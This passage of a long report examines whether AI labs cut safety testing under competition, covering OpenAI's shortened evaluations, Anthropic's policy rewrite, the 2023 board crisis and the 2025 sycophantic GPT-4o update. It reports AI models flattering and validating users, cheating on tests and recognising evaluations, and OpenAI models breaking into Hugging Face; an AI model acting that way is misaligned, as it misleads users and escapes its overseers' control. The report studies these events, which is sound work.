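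Other testing of GPT-4o lasted much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 outside testers worked on the model from early March to late June, starting about two months before the launch and finishing after it. OpenAI said that it held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work, which may explain part of the later testing. Much of the earlier testing used unfinished versions of the model, so it could not replace a careful evaluation of the final one. The preparedness team apparently agreed. Its representative told the Post, "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" and OpenAI committed to allowing more time in future.

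### From months to days

Less than a year later, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had days for o3, a reasoning model, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

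Some dangers take time to find. Testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

The Financial Times also found gaps in OpenAI's testing. The company had committed to fine-tuning its models, which means giving them extra training, to see how much they could help someone build a biological weapon, but it had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. It also ran some tests on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the public gets a different version from the one tested.

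OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI published four days after the newspaper's report, gives a fuller defence. It says new reasoning methods let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major training run, so its tests had to keep up with a "faster cadence".

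Under the updated framework, every covered model goes through automated tests before release. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would indicate a dangerous capability. If a model scores below those levels, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it needs no further testing. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a study in a biology laboratory or an attempt by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model.

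Automated testing is a reasonable answer to part of the complaint about shorter safety testing. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and repeat them for every new version, which human testers could never do. Comparing the calendar time spent testing GPT-4 and o3 therefore exaggerates how much testing OpenAI gave up. If successive models differ little, testers may also learn a good deal about a new model from the previous one's results.

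But automated tests only approximate the danger, and the studies that come closer are slow. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so these tests can no longer show that the risk is low, though they don't show that it is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results of such studies remain ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time a study ends. A company that releases models every few weeks has little time to wait for such evidence.

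Short tests are also riskier for a model near a threshold, where a small error can change the result. In o3's system card, OpenAI reported that the model did not reach the "High" level in any of the framework's three categories, which cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Two months later, Heidecke said he expected some of o3's successors to reach it for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). This suggests that o3 was close enough to the threshold to deserve more than a few days of testing, even if OpenAI's result was correct.

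In July 2026, some outside testers were still complaining that they had far less time than before to study models ahead of release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often had to share a single connection to the model, with a usage limit, so they could not run large tests in the time available.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced these problems to the testers' dependence on the labs. Companies give outsiders access voluntarily, he said, and "you have to stay on their good side". A tester who complains publicly about a short deadline may not get access to the next model.

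Some of the testers' difficulties have little to do with product schedules. Models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test based on serious unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. A lab with no customers would face the same costs, but it could give testers more time and better access. Axios does not identify the labs behind the short deadlines, so its report shows that the problem continued after 2025 but not how common it is.

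Some evaluators would rather test models during training than just before a launch. This would catch dangers earlier and make a launch date less likely to cut the tests short. After testing o3, METR warned that testing before release was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", The Decoder reported in *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*.

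### Models that arrive before their safety reports

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that the model still had no model card on April 9. In July 2023, Google had promised the White House that it would publish a report for every major release that advanced the state of the art, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct and at the Seoul summit.

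Google DeepMind said it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It had said the same a week earlier. It did not answer questions about whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model.

Google was not the only company criticized for its safety reporting. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after releasing the product, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, concluded that companies unable to keep even these basic promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly".

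A company can finish its tests and still need weeks to write them up, so a late model card does not mean that it released an untested model. But Google could have held Gemini 2.5 Pro until the report was ready, and chose not to. In the meantime, people were using the model, and nobody outside Google could check the company's assurance about its tests. California's reporting law should make it rarer for companies to release a model before its report.

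### OpenAI's "code red"

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which outperformed OpenAI's best model on several tests. Two weeks later, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo and told employees to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. He also promised a new reasoning model the following week, which he said beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed growing subscription revenue to satisfy investors.

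OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the target up to December 9, according to a Verge report cited in iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red'* (2025). The model came out on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

OpenAI disputed this account. Its executives told reporters it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, its head of applications, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week". OpenAI had been building the model for many months, and customers including Zoom and Shopify had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, noted that this would mean the model was complete before the code red.

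Both accounts could be mostly true. A lab can't build a model in ten days in response to a rival's launch, but it can release a finished one a week or two early. The effect on safety depends on how OpenAI would have used the extra time. The earlier release mattered little if OpenAI would only have added servers, but it mattered more if the company would have continued safety testing. It isn't clear from the reports which it would have done. Simo said the model had improved on "pretty much every dimension of safety", such as its handling of conversations about self-harm, and that the company releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures.

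The code red is weaker evidence that OpenAI took resources away from safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman asked staff to delay work on autonomous agents and advertising. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that he also told teams to pause work on AGI and on Sora 2, a video app. These reports do not mention safety researchers. If OpenAI did move people from AGI research to ChatGPT, competition may have sped up its public releases while slowing its work on stronger systems. People who worry mainly about the pace of development might welcome that.

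Such campaigns could still hurt safety work if they happen often. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared several code reds, each time telling employees to drop lower-priority tasks. Safety research that no launch depends on is easy to drop. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI days after GPT-4o's launch, complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products", but there are no public figures for how many people or chips a code red took from safety research.

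### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

A lab can also respond to competition by changing its rules. In its updated framework of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed such a system, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to back this up.

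The reasoning behind the clause is that safeguards on one model do less good when an attacker can use another. If a rival's model will explain how to build a weapon, someone blocked by OpenAI's filters can use that model instead. Strict filters would then mostly inconvenience OpenAI's legitimate users.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause immediately drew criticism. Its main weakness is that it ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the behaviour of the least careful capable lab. OpenAI has to do better than that lab, but not necessarily much better. It would also decide for itself whether the overall risk had increased, while a rival was taking its customers. The promised public announcement is the best protection, because outsiders would at least know that the standard had fallen.

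A careless rival can have some influence on OpenAI's release decisions even if OpenAI never invokes the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the existing risk from other companies' models. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much harm a release would add, but it means a rival's carelessness can make an ordinary approval easier.

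Vague wording gives a lab even more discretion. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, one way for a model to reach "Critical" cyber capability is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an expert quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) said it was unclear whether the flaws they had used would meet this definition. A lab under pressure to launch could have used that doubt to justify continuing. In August, however, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level and slowed development, so at least in that case it did not insist on the most convenient interpretation.

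### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy made a much firmer promise to pause. The company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*) if its safety procedures fell behind, regardless of what its rivals did.

The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 replaced it. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps a firm promise to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress:

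| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |

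Anthropic is unlikely to be in either situation soon. Its rivals are level with it or close behind, and it seldom has strong evidence about all of their safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in a close race against labs whose caution is uncertain, which is the case where the old promise was most useful. An April 2026 revision clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit, as any company can.

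Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also cited the ambiguous thresholds, the safeguards it could not build alone, and a political climate hostile to regulation. It quoted a RAND report that calls the highest level of security against theft, meant to stop the most capable governments, "currently not possible".

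These are serious reasons, and a company should not make a promise that it expects to break. But the change is clear evidence that competition weakened a safety rule, because Anthropic gives competition as its main reason. The company concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in advance, as its models were approaching the levels where the promise might have restricted it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research.

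Anthropic considered defining the safeguards for future models in a way that would be easy to satisfy, which would have loosened its rules less visibly. It rejected this because it would undermine the policy's purpose. Withdrawing the promise openly was more honest and let critics object.

Anthropic made an earlier, less noticed change on May 14, 2025, when it amended a footnote so that its third-level security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. It first activated that level of safeguards the same month. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, and that the few employees who could steal one added little risk. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just before having to meet it, which invites the suspicion that the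 deadline prompted the change.

A lab may still act cautiously after dropping a written promise. Six weeks after rewriting its policy, Anthropic announced that it would hold back Claude Mythos, although its new policy didn't firmly commit it to do so. But METR's December 2025 count of companies with conditions for halting development included Anthropic on the basis of the old policy, and such a count can become outdated within weeks if a company changes its rules.

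### Costs that labs accepted

Labs have also spent money and given up revenue for safety. Anthropic says its earlier policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, because employees understood that they could not launch certain models without them. When it could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, it applied them anyway. It describes the costs as "reasonable". This is good evidence that a lab will make moderate sacrifices for safety, but we can infer little from it about whether the lab would accept a year's delay.

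OpenAI announced more testing for biological risk in June 2025, two months after the reports of shortened tests. In 2026 it paused some of its training and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before launch, which cost it far more. Its 2026 record is therefore considerably better than you would expect from a company that always put the launch first.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that a stricter schedule for safety work can lead to rushed and worse tests, even without commercial pressure. Its first policy required a full evaluation every three months, which it found forced teams to evaluate frequently instead of improving their methods. On one occasion they finished three days late and, according to Anthropic, did better work as a result. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, although a model can improve a good deal in that time.

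Labs also delay releases for reasons other than caution. According to The Verge's article on GPT-5.2, which TechYes reposted, OpenAI's planned release dates often shift because of development problems, a shortage of server capacity or rivals' announcements. Outsiders may therefore credit a lab with restraint when it was waiting for server capacity. A lab can also use such a delay to finish its safety tests without pushing the release back further.

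### What reaches the press

Most of the evidence about testing time comes from anonymous employees and testers. They had good reason to withhold their names (the Post's sources said they feared retaliation), but anonymity makes it hard to know whether eight people saw the same problem independently or heard about it from one another. The evidence on GPT-4o is stronger than most because an OpenAI representative confirmed that testing was squeezed into one week.

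News reports are also a poor guide to how often commercial pressure overrides safety concerns. Suppose that safety staff ask for more time before 20 launches, and that leaders agree 16 times and refuse four times. If the press reports two of the refusals but only one of the delays, readers will conclude that leaders usually refuse.

The public record can also make labs look more careful than they are. Employees who fear for their jobs may keep quiet about a refusal, while a company has good reason to publicise a delay that makes it look responsible. Several of the best-known delays of 2026 are public because the labs announced them. A lab whose employees rarely talk to reporters will also look more careful than one whose employees often do, so the larger number of stories about OpenAI doesn't establish that it tests less than Google or Anthropic.

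None of the reports about shortened tests identifies a dangerous capability that OpenAI missed and a longer test would have caught. This is only somewhat reassuring, because hurried testers would not know what they had missed, and the models of 2024 and 2025 were probably too weak for most mistakes to be catastrophic. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the Post in 2024 that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies were faithfully following their own policies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents are more reliable evidence than the leaks in one respect, because the companies published them under their own names. Both companies wrote in them that a careless rival could lead them to change what they require of themselves.

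## What the labs' internal disputes were about

The employees who complained about GPT-4o's single week of testing did so anonymously, but others have criticised their labs under their own names, usually after leaving. In 2026 several former OpenAI executives and directors testified under oath about their disputes. Until that year, few of the labs' disputes were mainly about how fast to train or release models, although money played a part in several and people tend to remember them as fights between safety and profit.

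### The founders of Anthropic leave OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela, its vice president of safety and policy, also left. Both later criticised the company and Altman, according to Fortune (2025).

Dario Amodei complained that OpenAI's leaders did not take the dangers seriously enough. He was not objecting to building larger models, since he and Anthropic's other founders started the company to build them. They may have wanted slower releases, as Anthropic's delay of the first Claude suggests. But that delay came in 2022, after they had left OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of what they had argued about there.

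Most of what is known about this dispute comes from people who now compete with OpenAI and recruit staff partly by presenting their lab as the more careful one, so the cause is harder to establish than the effect. The dispute led to a race between two companies, and anyone still at OpenAI who shared the worries of the rival lab's founders lost some senior allies.

### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. It said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*), and it gave no example. Without further explanation, many people assumed that directors who feared a catastrophe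 had tried to stop a chief executive who was in a hurry to sell products.

It was plausible that OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman over the pace of commercialization. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, was leading the company's research on controlling superintelligence, and ChatGPT had just turned OpenAI into a commercial giant. The reaction made this explanation more convincing. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, openly backed Altman, and hundreds of employees signed a letter demanding his return, as Fortune (2024) reported. But the employees were protesting against the board, not asking for a faster or slower pace. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and the directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley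 left the board.

Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, then chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct an outside review and oversaw its work, according to OpenAI (2023). The firm conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents, OpenAI said in March 2024. OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported the main finding, that Altman's dismissal resulted from a loss of trust and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Taylor said the old board had acted in good faith but had not foreseen the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop (2024).

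This finding calls for caution because the two directors who oversaw the review joined the board when Altman returned, and outsiders can't check the summary against the report. The review also cleared Altman only of wrongdoing that would have required the board to dismiss him, and a board may reasonably dismiss a chief executive for less. But the directors who voted against Altman have since agreed with the review on the main point.

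### What the witnesses in Musk v. Altman said

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, arguing that it had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a business. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the jury rejected his claims because he had filed them too late, without ruling on their merits. The verdict therefore neither confirms nor refutes the testimony, which is still the most detailed account of why the board acted.

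Toner said there was "no one single cause". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, and said the discussions began when Sutskever confided some of his own concerns. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever had been thinking about these concerns for about a year. McCauley said the directors had real doubts about whether they could believe what Altman told them.

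Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. She said her problem with him was "Sam creating chaos", not safety, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. None of these four witnesses cited the speed of OpenAI's research as a reason for the dismissal.

In late 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling its board. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about this (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Toner, also a director, said she first learned of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it.

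The other episode concerned a safety review. Murati testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Musk's lawyers made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, which was probably the same model. They asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely said none was required. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and his answer depended on facts the lawyers still had to prove.

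In both episodes, the directors objected that Altman had kept them out of the decision. They did not say that OpenAI should have released the model later. But telling the board only after a launch, or skipping a safety review, removes a chance to delay or stop the release. Murati's distinction between chaos and safety is therefore less clear than she made it sound, especially since by her own account at least one of Altman's false statements was about a safety check.

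Fear of what AI might become also made the distrust more urgent. In 2023, according to reporting by the journalist Karen Hao that Fortune relayed, Murati told staff she did not feel comfortable about Altman "leading us to AGI", and Sutskever said Altman was not the person who should have his finger on the button. A chief executive who misleads colleagues is a problem at any software company, but a much worse one at a company that expects to build something smarter than people. The popular account is right that worries about powerful AI mattered but wrong about the immediate cause, since the directors were not trying to slow OpenAI down. Money helps explain why the directors lost, but it is a weaker explanation for why they acted.

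Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. According to Quartz (2026), he called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification. Many of the witnesses had reasons to be unkind to him. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with Musk, and Murati and Sutskever now run rival labs. But Sutskever wrote his memo in 2023, before he had his own company to promote. He and Murati were also not determined to remove Altman at any cost. Both supported his return because they feared that OpenAI would collapse without him.

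The crisis left the board weaker and Altman stronger. He rejoined the board in March 2024, and it announced its full confidence in him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they had replaced.

### Jan Leike and the Superalignment team

Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its remaining members to other research groups.

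Sutskever left politely and called the company's progress miraculous. Leike, by contrast, wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders and had finally reached a breaking point, according to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report in Chinese. He also complained about "shiny products", said OpenAI had to devote more resources to preparing for its more powerful future models, and said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

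Leike's complaint was about priorities. He did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o, which it had launched days earlier, or to train its models more slowly, and he soon joined Anthropic, which was also building frontier models. His complaint is stronger evidence than a research manager's usual wish for more computing power because OpenAI had promised his team a definite share. Without figures for what the team received, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fell short, or by how much, but this is the clearest case of a senior person saying that safety research lost out to products.

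By August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was saying that resignations had decimated the company's AGI safety researchers. Fortune (2024) listed eight who had left besides Sutskever and Leike, including John Schulman, another co-founder. *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Murati and two senior research leaders announced on September 25 that they were leaving too. Altman was then planning to remove the company from the nonprofit's control, but the timing alone does not show that they objected to the plan.

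Later that year OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI, including the danger that a few companies would control too much of it. Campbell, a member of the team, testified that OpenAI let members look for other jobs in the company, but she left because she saw none that would let her continue the work. During her years there, she had seen the company focus less on research and more on commercial products. Lawyers cross-examining her asked about the massive computing power that AI development requires, some of which came from OpenAI's deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

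She and OpenAI disagree about what the mission requires. If OpenAI must build AGI itself to fulfil its mission, products that pay for computers serve that mission. But if its task is to make sure AGI goes well, whoever builds it, a team studying the risks may be worth more than another product.

### Four departures in 2026

On the day Murati resigned, Altman announced a "mission alignment" team, led by Joshua Achiam, to promote OpenAI's stated purpose of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year and a half later, in early 2026, moving its seven members elsewhere and giving Achiam the title of chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

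Achiam left OpenAI in July after nearly nine years. He told staff that no specific incident had prompted his decision and that he planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major labs, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarises a Wired report.

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left that summer. So did Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there for less than a year. Achiam's explanation doesn't suggest that he left in protest against the pace of development, and there is even less evidence about why the other three left. OpenAI was also replacing other executives as it prepared to sell shares. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the head of its revenue organisation changed in August.

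Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president, Mia Glaese, at the time of Heidecke's departure. Glaese was to bring safety work further into the research teams. OpenAI argued that good safety decisions require understanding what a model can do, and that good research decisions require understanding how they might affect safety.

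That is reasonable, since a safety team that meets a model only at the end can do little except object. But the same executive is now responsible for both research progress and its safety, so she may settle a conflict between them before anyone above her hears about it. The first months after the merger were fairly reassuring, since OpenAI paused some of its training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

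Frequent turnover is a problem even when nobody leaves in anger. The AI analyst Andrew Curran compared leading safety at OpenAI to a cursed post in the Harry Potter books. Someone new to the job will usually find it harder to refuse a launch than someone who has worked with the company's leaders for years.

Employees may still influence a lab's pace by leaving or threatening to. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause, according to Axios. This is an outsider's judgement, but it is plausible because OpenAI depends on researchers whom rivals want to hire.

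### A staff meeting about slowing down

The pace of development itself was at issue in the second week of September 2026, when Altman told OpenAI's employees at an all-hands meeting that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other labs. He acknowledged that competitors might refuse, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, citing Bloomberg.

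Altman does not seem to have been resisting his staff. Many of them, including his chief scientist, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Days after the meeting, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI should neither train nor deploy a model without a credible case that people could control and monitor it. He called the Hugging Face break-in the company's biggest wake-up call. The same week, Huo (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* that OpenAI would delay its share sale.

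A chip shortage might have given OpenAI a commercial reason for caution, but the timing doesn't fit this explanation well. OpenAI had just stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because existing customers were using so much of its capacity for Astra, and slower training would free chips for them. However, its August pause began before the public could use Astra and ended just as demand was about to rise.

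Later that month, OpenAI paused training again and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for its rivals, although Altman had presented a slowdown as something the labs might do together.

### Critics from Anthropic and xAI

The week of Altman's meeting, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the major labs in a viral X post of racing toward superintelligence without adequate safeguards. Zarkesh made a similar complaint about Anthropic in a letter to former colleagues there. Both were worried about how fast labs develop AI, whereas the OpenAI directors of 2023 had complained about what Altman told them.

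Anthropic has had no public crisis comparable to OpenAI's in 2023, but this is weak evidence that its employees agree about pace. An employee who can sign a statement like *Pacing the Frontier* alongside the chief executive has less reason to resign in protest, even if the two want very different things from it.

In June 2026, a former engineer at xAI, Musk's AI company, sued the company, claiming it had fired him for repeatedly warning about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he now heads an AI safety think tank. These are allegations, and they concern how a product behaves more than how quickly it is released. If they are true, other employees have a good reason not to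 raise concerns.

### Who leaves and who speaks

People who leave a lab are not a representative sample of its staff. Suppose that 20 of a lab's 100 safety researchers think it is moving too fast, and that 10 of them resign, along with 8 of the other 80. Ten of the 18 who leave are worried about pace, compared with only a fifth of the original 100. The worried researchers are also more likely to explain publicly why they left, so an outsider who counts resignation letters could easily conclude that nearly everyone inside was alarmed.

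Employees who stay silent may still disagree with the company. They may have signed contracts that forbid them to criticise it, and many own shares whose value depends on its success. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed during the trial that his stake was worth $30 billion. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers allowed it to cancel the vested shares of departing employees who would not promise not to criticise it. The company dropped these terms after they became public. If someone left quietly before then, we can infer very little about what they thought.

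Many of OpenAI's best-known critics, including the Amodeis, Sutskever, Murati and Leike, joined or founded competitors, which gives them an interest in describing OpenAI as careless. Their criticism could still be right, and people who distrust one lab's leaders would naturally want to work somewhere else.

### Money, forecasts, computing power and trust

There are four competing explanations for these disputes. Leaders may have wanted revenue while their critics wanted safety. People may also have disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous, competed for scarce computing power, or distrusted those in charge. The table shows how well the evidence supports each explanation. It leaves out the four departures of 2026 because too little is known about their causes.

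| Dispute | Money against safety | Forecasts of danger | Computing power | Distrust of leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, 2020 | Weak | Strong | None | Strong |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Weak | Some | None | Strong |
| Leike and Campbell, 2024 | Strong | Some | Some | Some |
| Altman's staff meeting, 2026 | Some | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Coxon and Zarkesh, 2026 | Some | Strong | None | Some |

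The conflict between money and safety is clearest in 2024, when OpenAI dissolved teams that studied long-term risks while its products grew. But outsiders can mistake a difference in forecasts for greed. An executive who expects dangerous AI in fifteen years may sincerely think that this year's chips should go to products, a decision that a researcher who expects it in three will see as reckless. Altman's change of tone in 2026 fits a change of forecast fairly well, because it followed an accident at his company and came when slowing down was expensive.

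Competition for computing power explains the least about these disputes by itself. Only Leike complained about it directly, and his complaint is hard to separate from the one about money, because revenue from products pays for the chips and the products also run on them.

Distrust best explains the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, and it affects pacing even when nobody is arguing about speed. To keep to a safe pace, a lab needs the people responsible for slowing it down to know what it is about to release. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati, who had all worked closely with Altman, testified that they could not rely on him to tell them the truth.

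## Does public release reveal faults that private testing misses?

OpenAI argues that public use exposes faults that private tests miss, and this is one of its main reasons for releasing models early. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 support the narrower claim that realistic use exposes such faults. In two of them, OpenAI's own staff noticed that something was wrong before the public did.

### The update that flattered its users

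In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too flattering and agreeable. It told people they were geniuses, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update. Automated tests covered skills such as maths and coding, and safety tests mostly checked for harm a malicious user could do. Experienced staff chatted with the model to judge its manner. OpenAI then A/B tested the update, giving it to a small number of users to see whether they preferred it to the old version.

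None of these tests was designed to detect sycophancy, although OpenAI's own specification for its models' behaviour had a section against it, according to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The model's sycophancy came from several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

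OpenAI says some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a more damaging account, based on the New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. But the A/B testers preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily, so OpenAI launched it. The accounts differ on whether anyone had named the fault, but in both, OpenAI put its data on users' preferences ahead of its testers' judgement.

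OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and users complained right away. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It admitted that the launch had been "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over such behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

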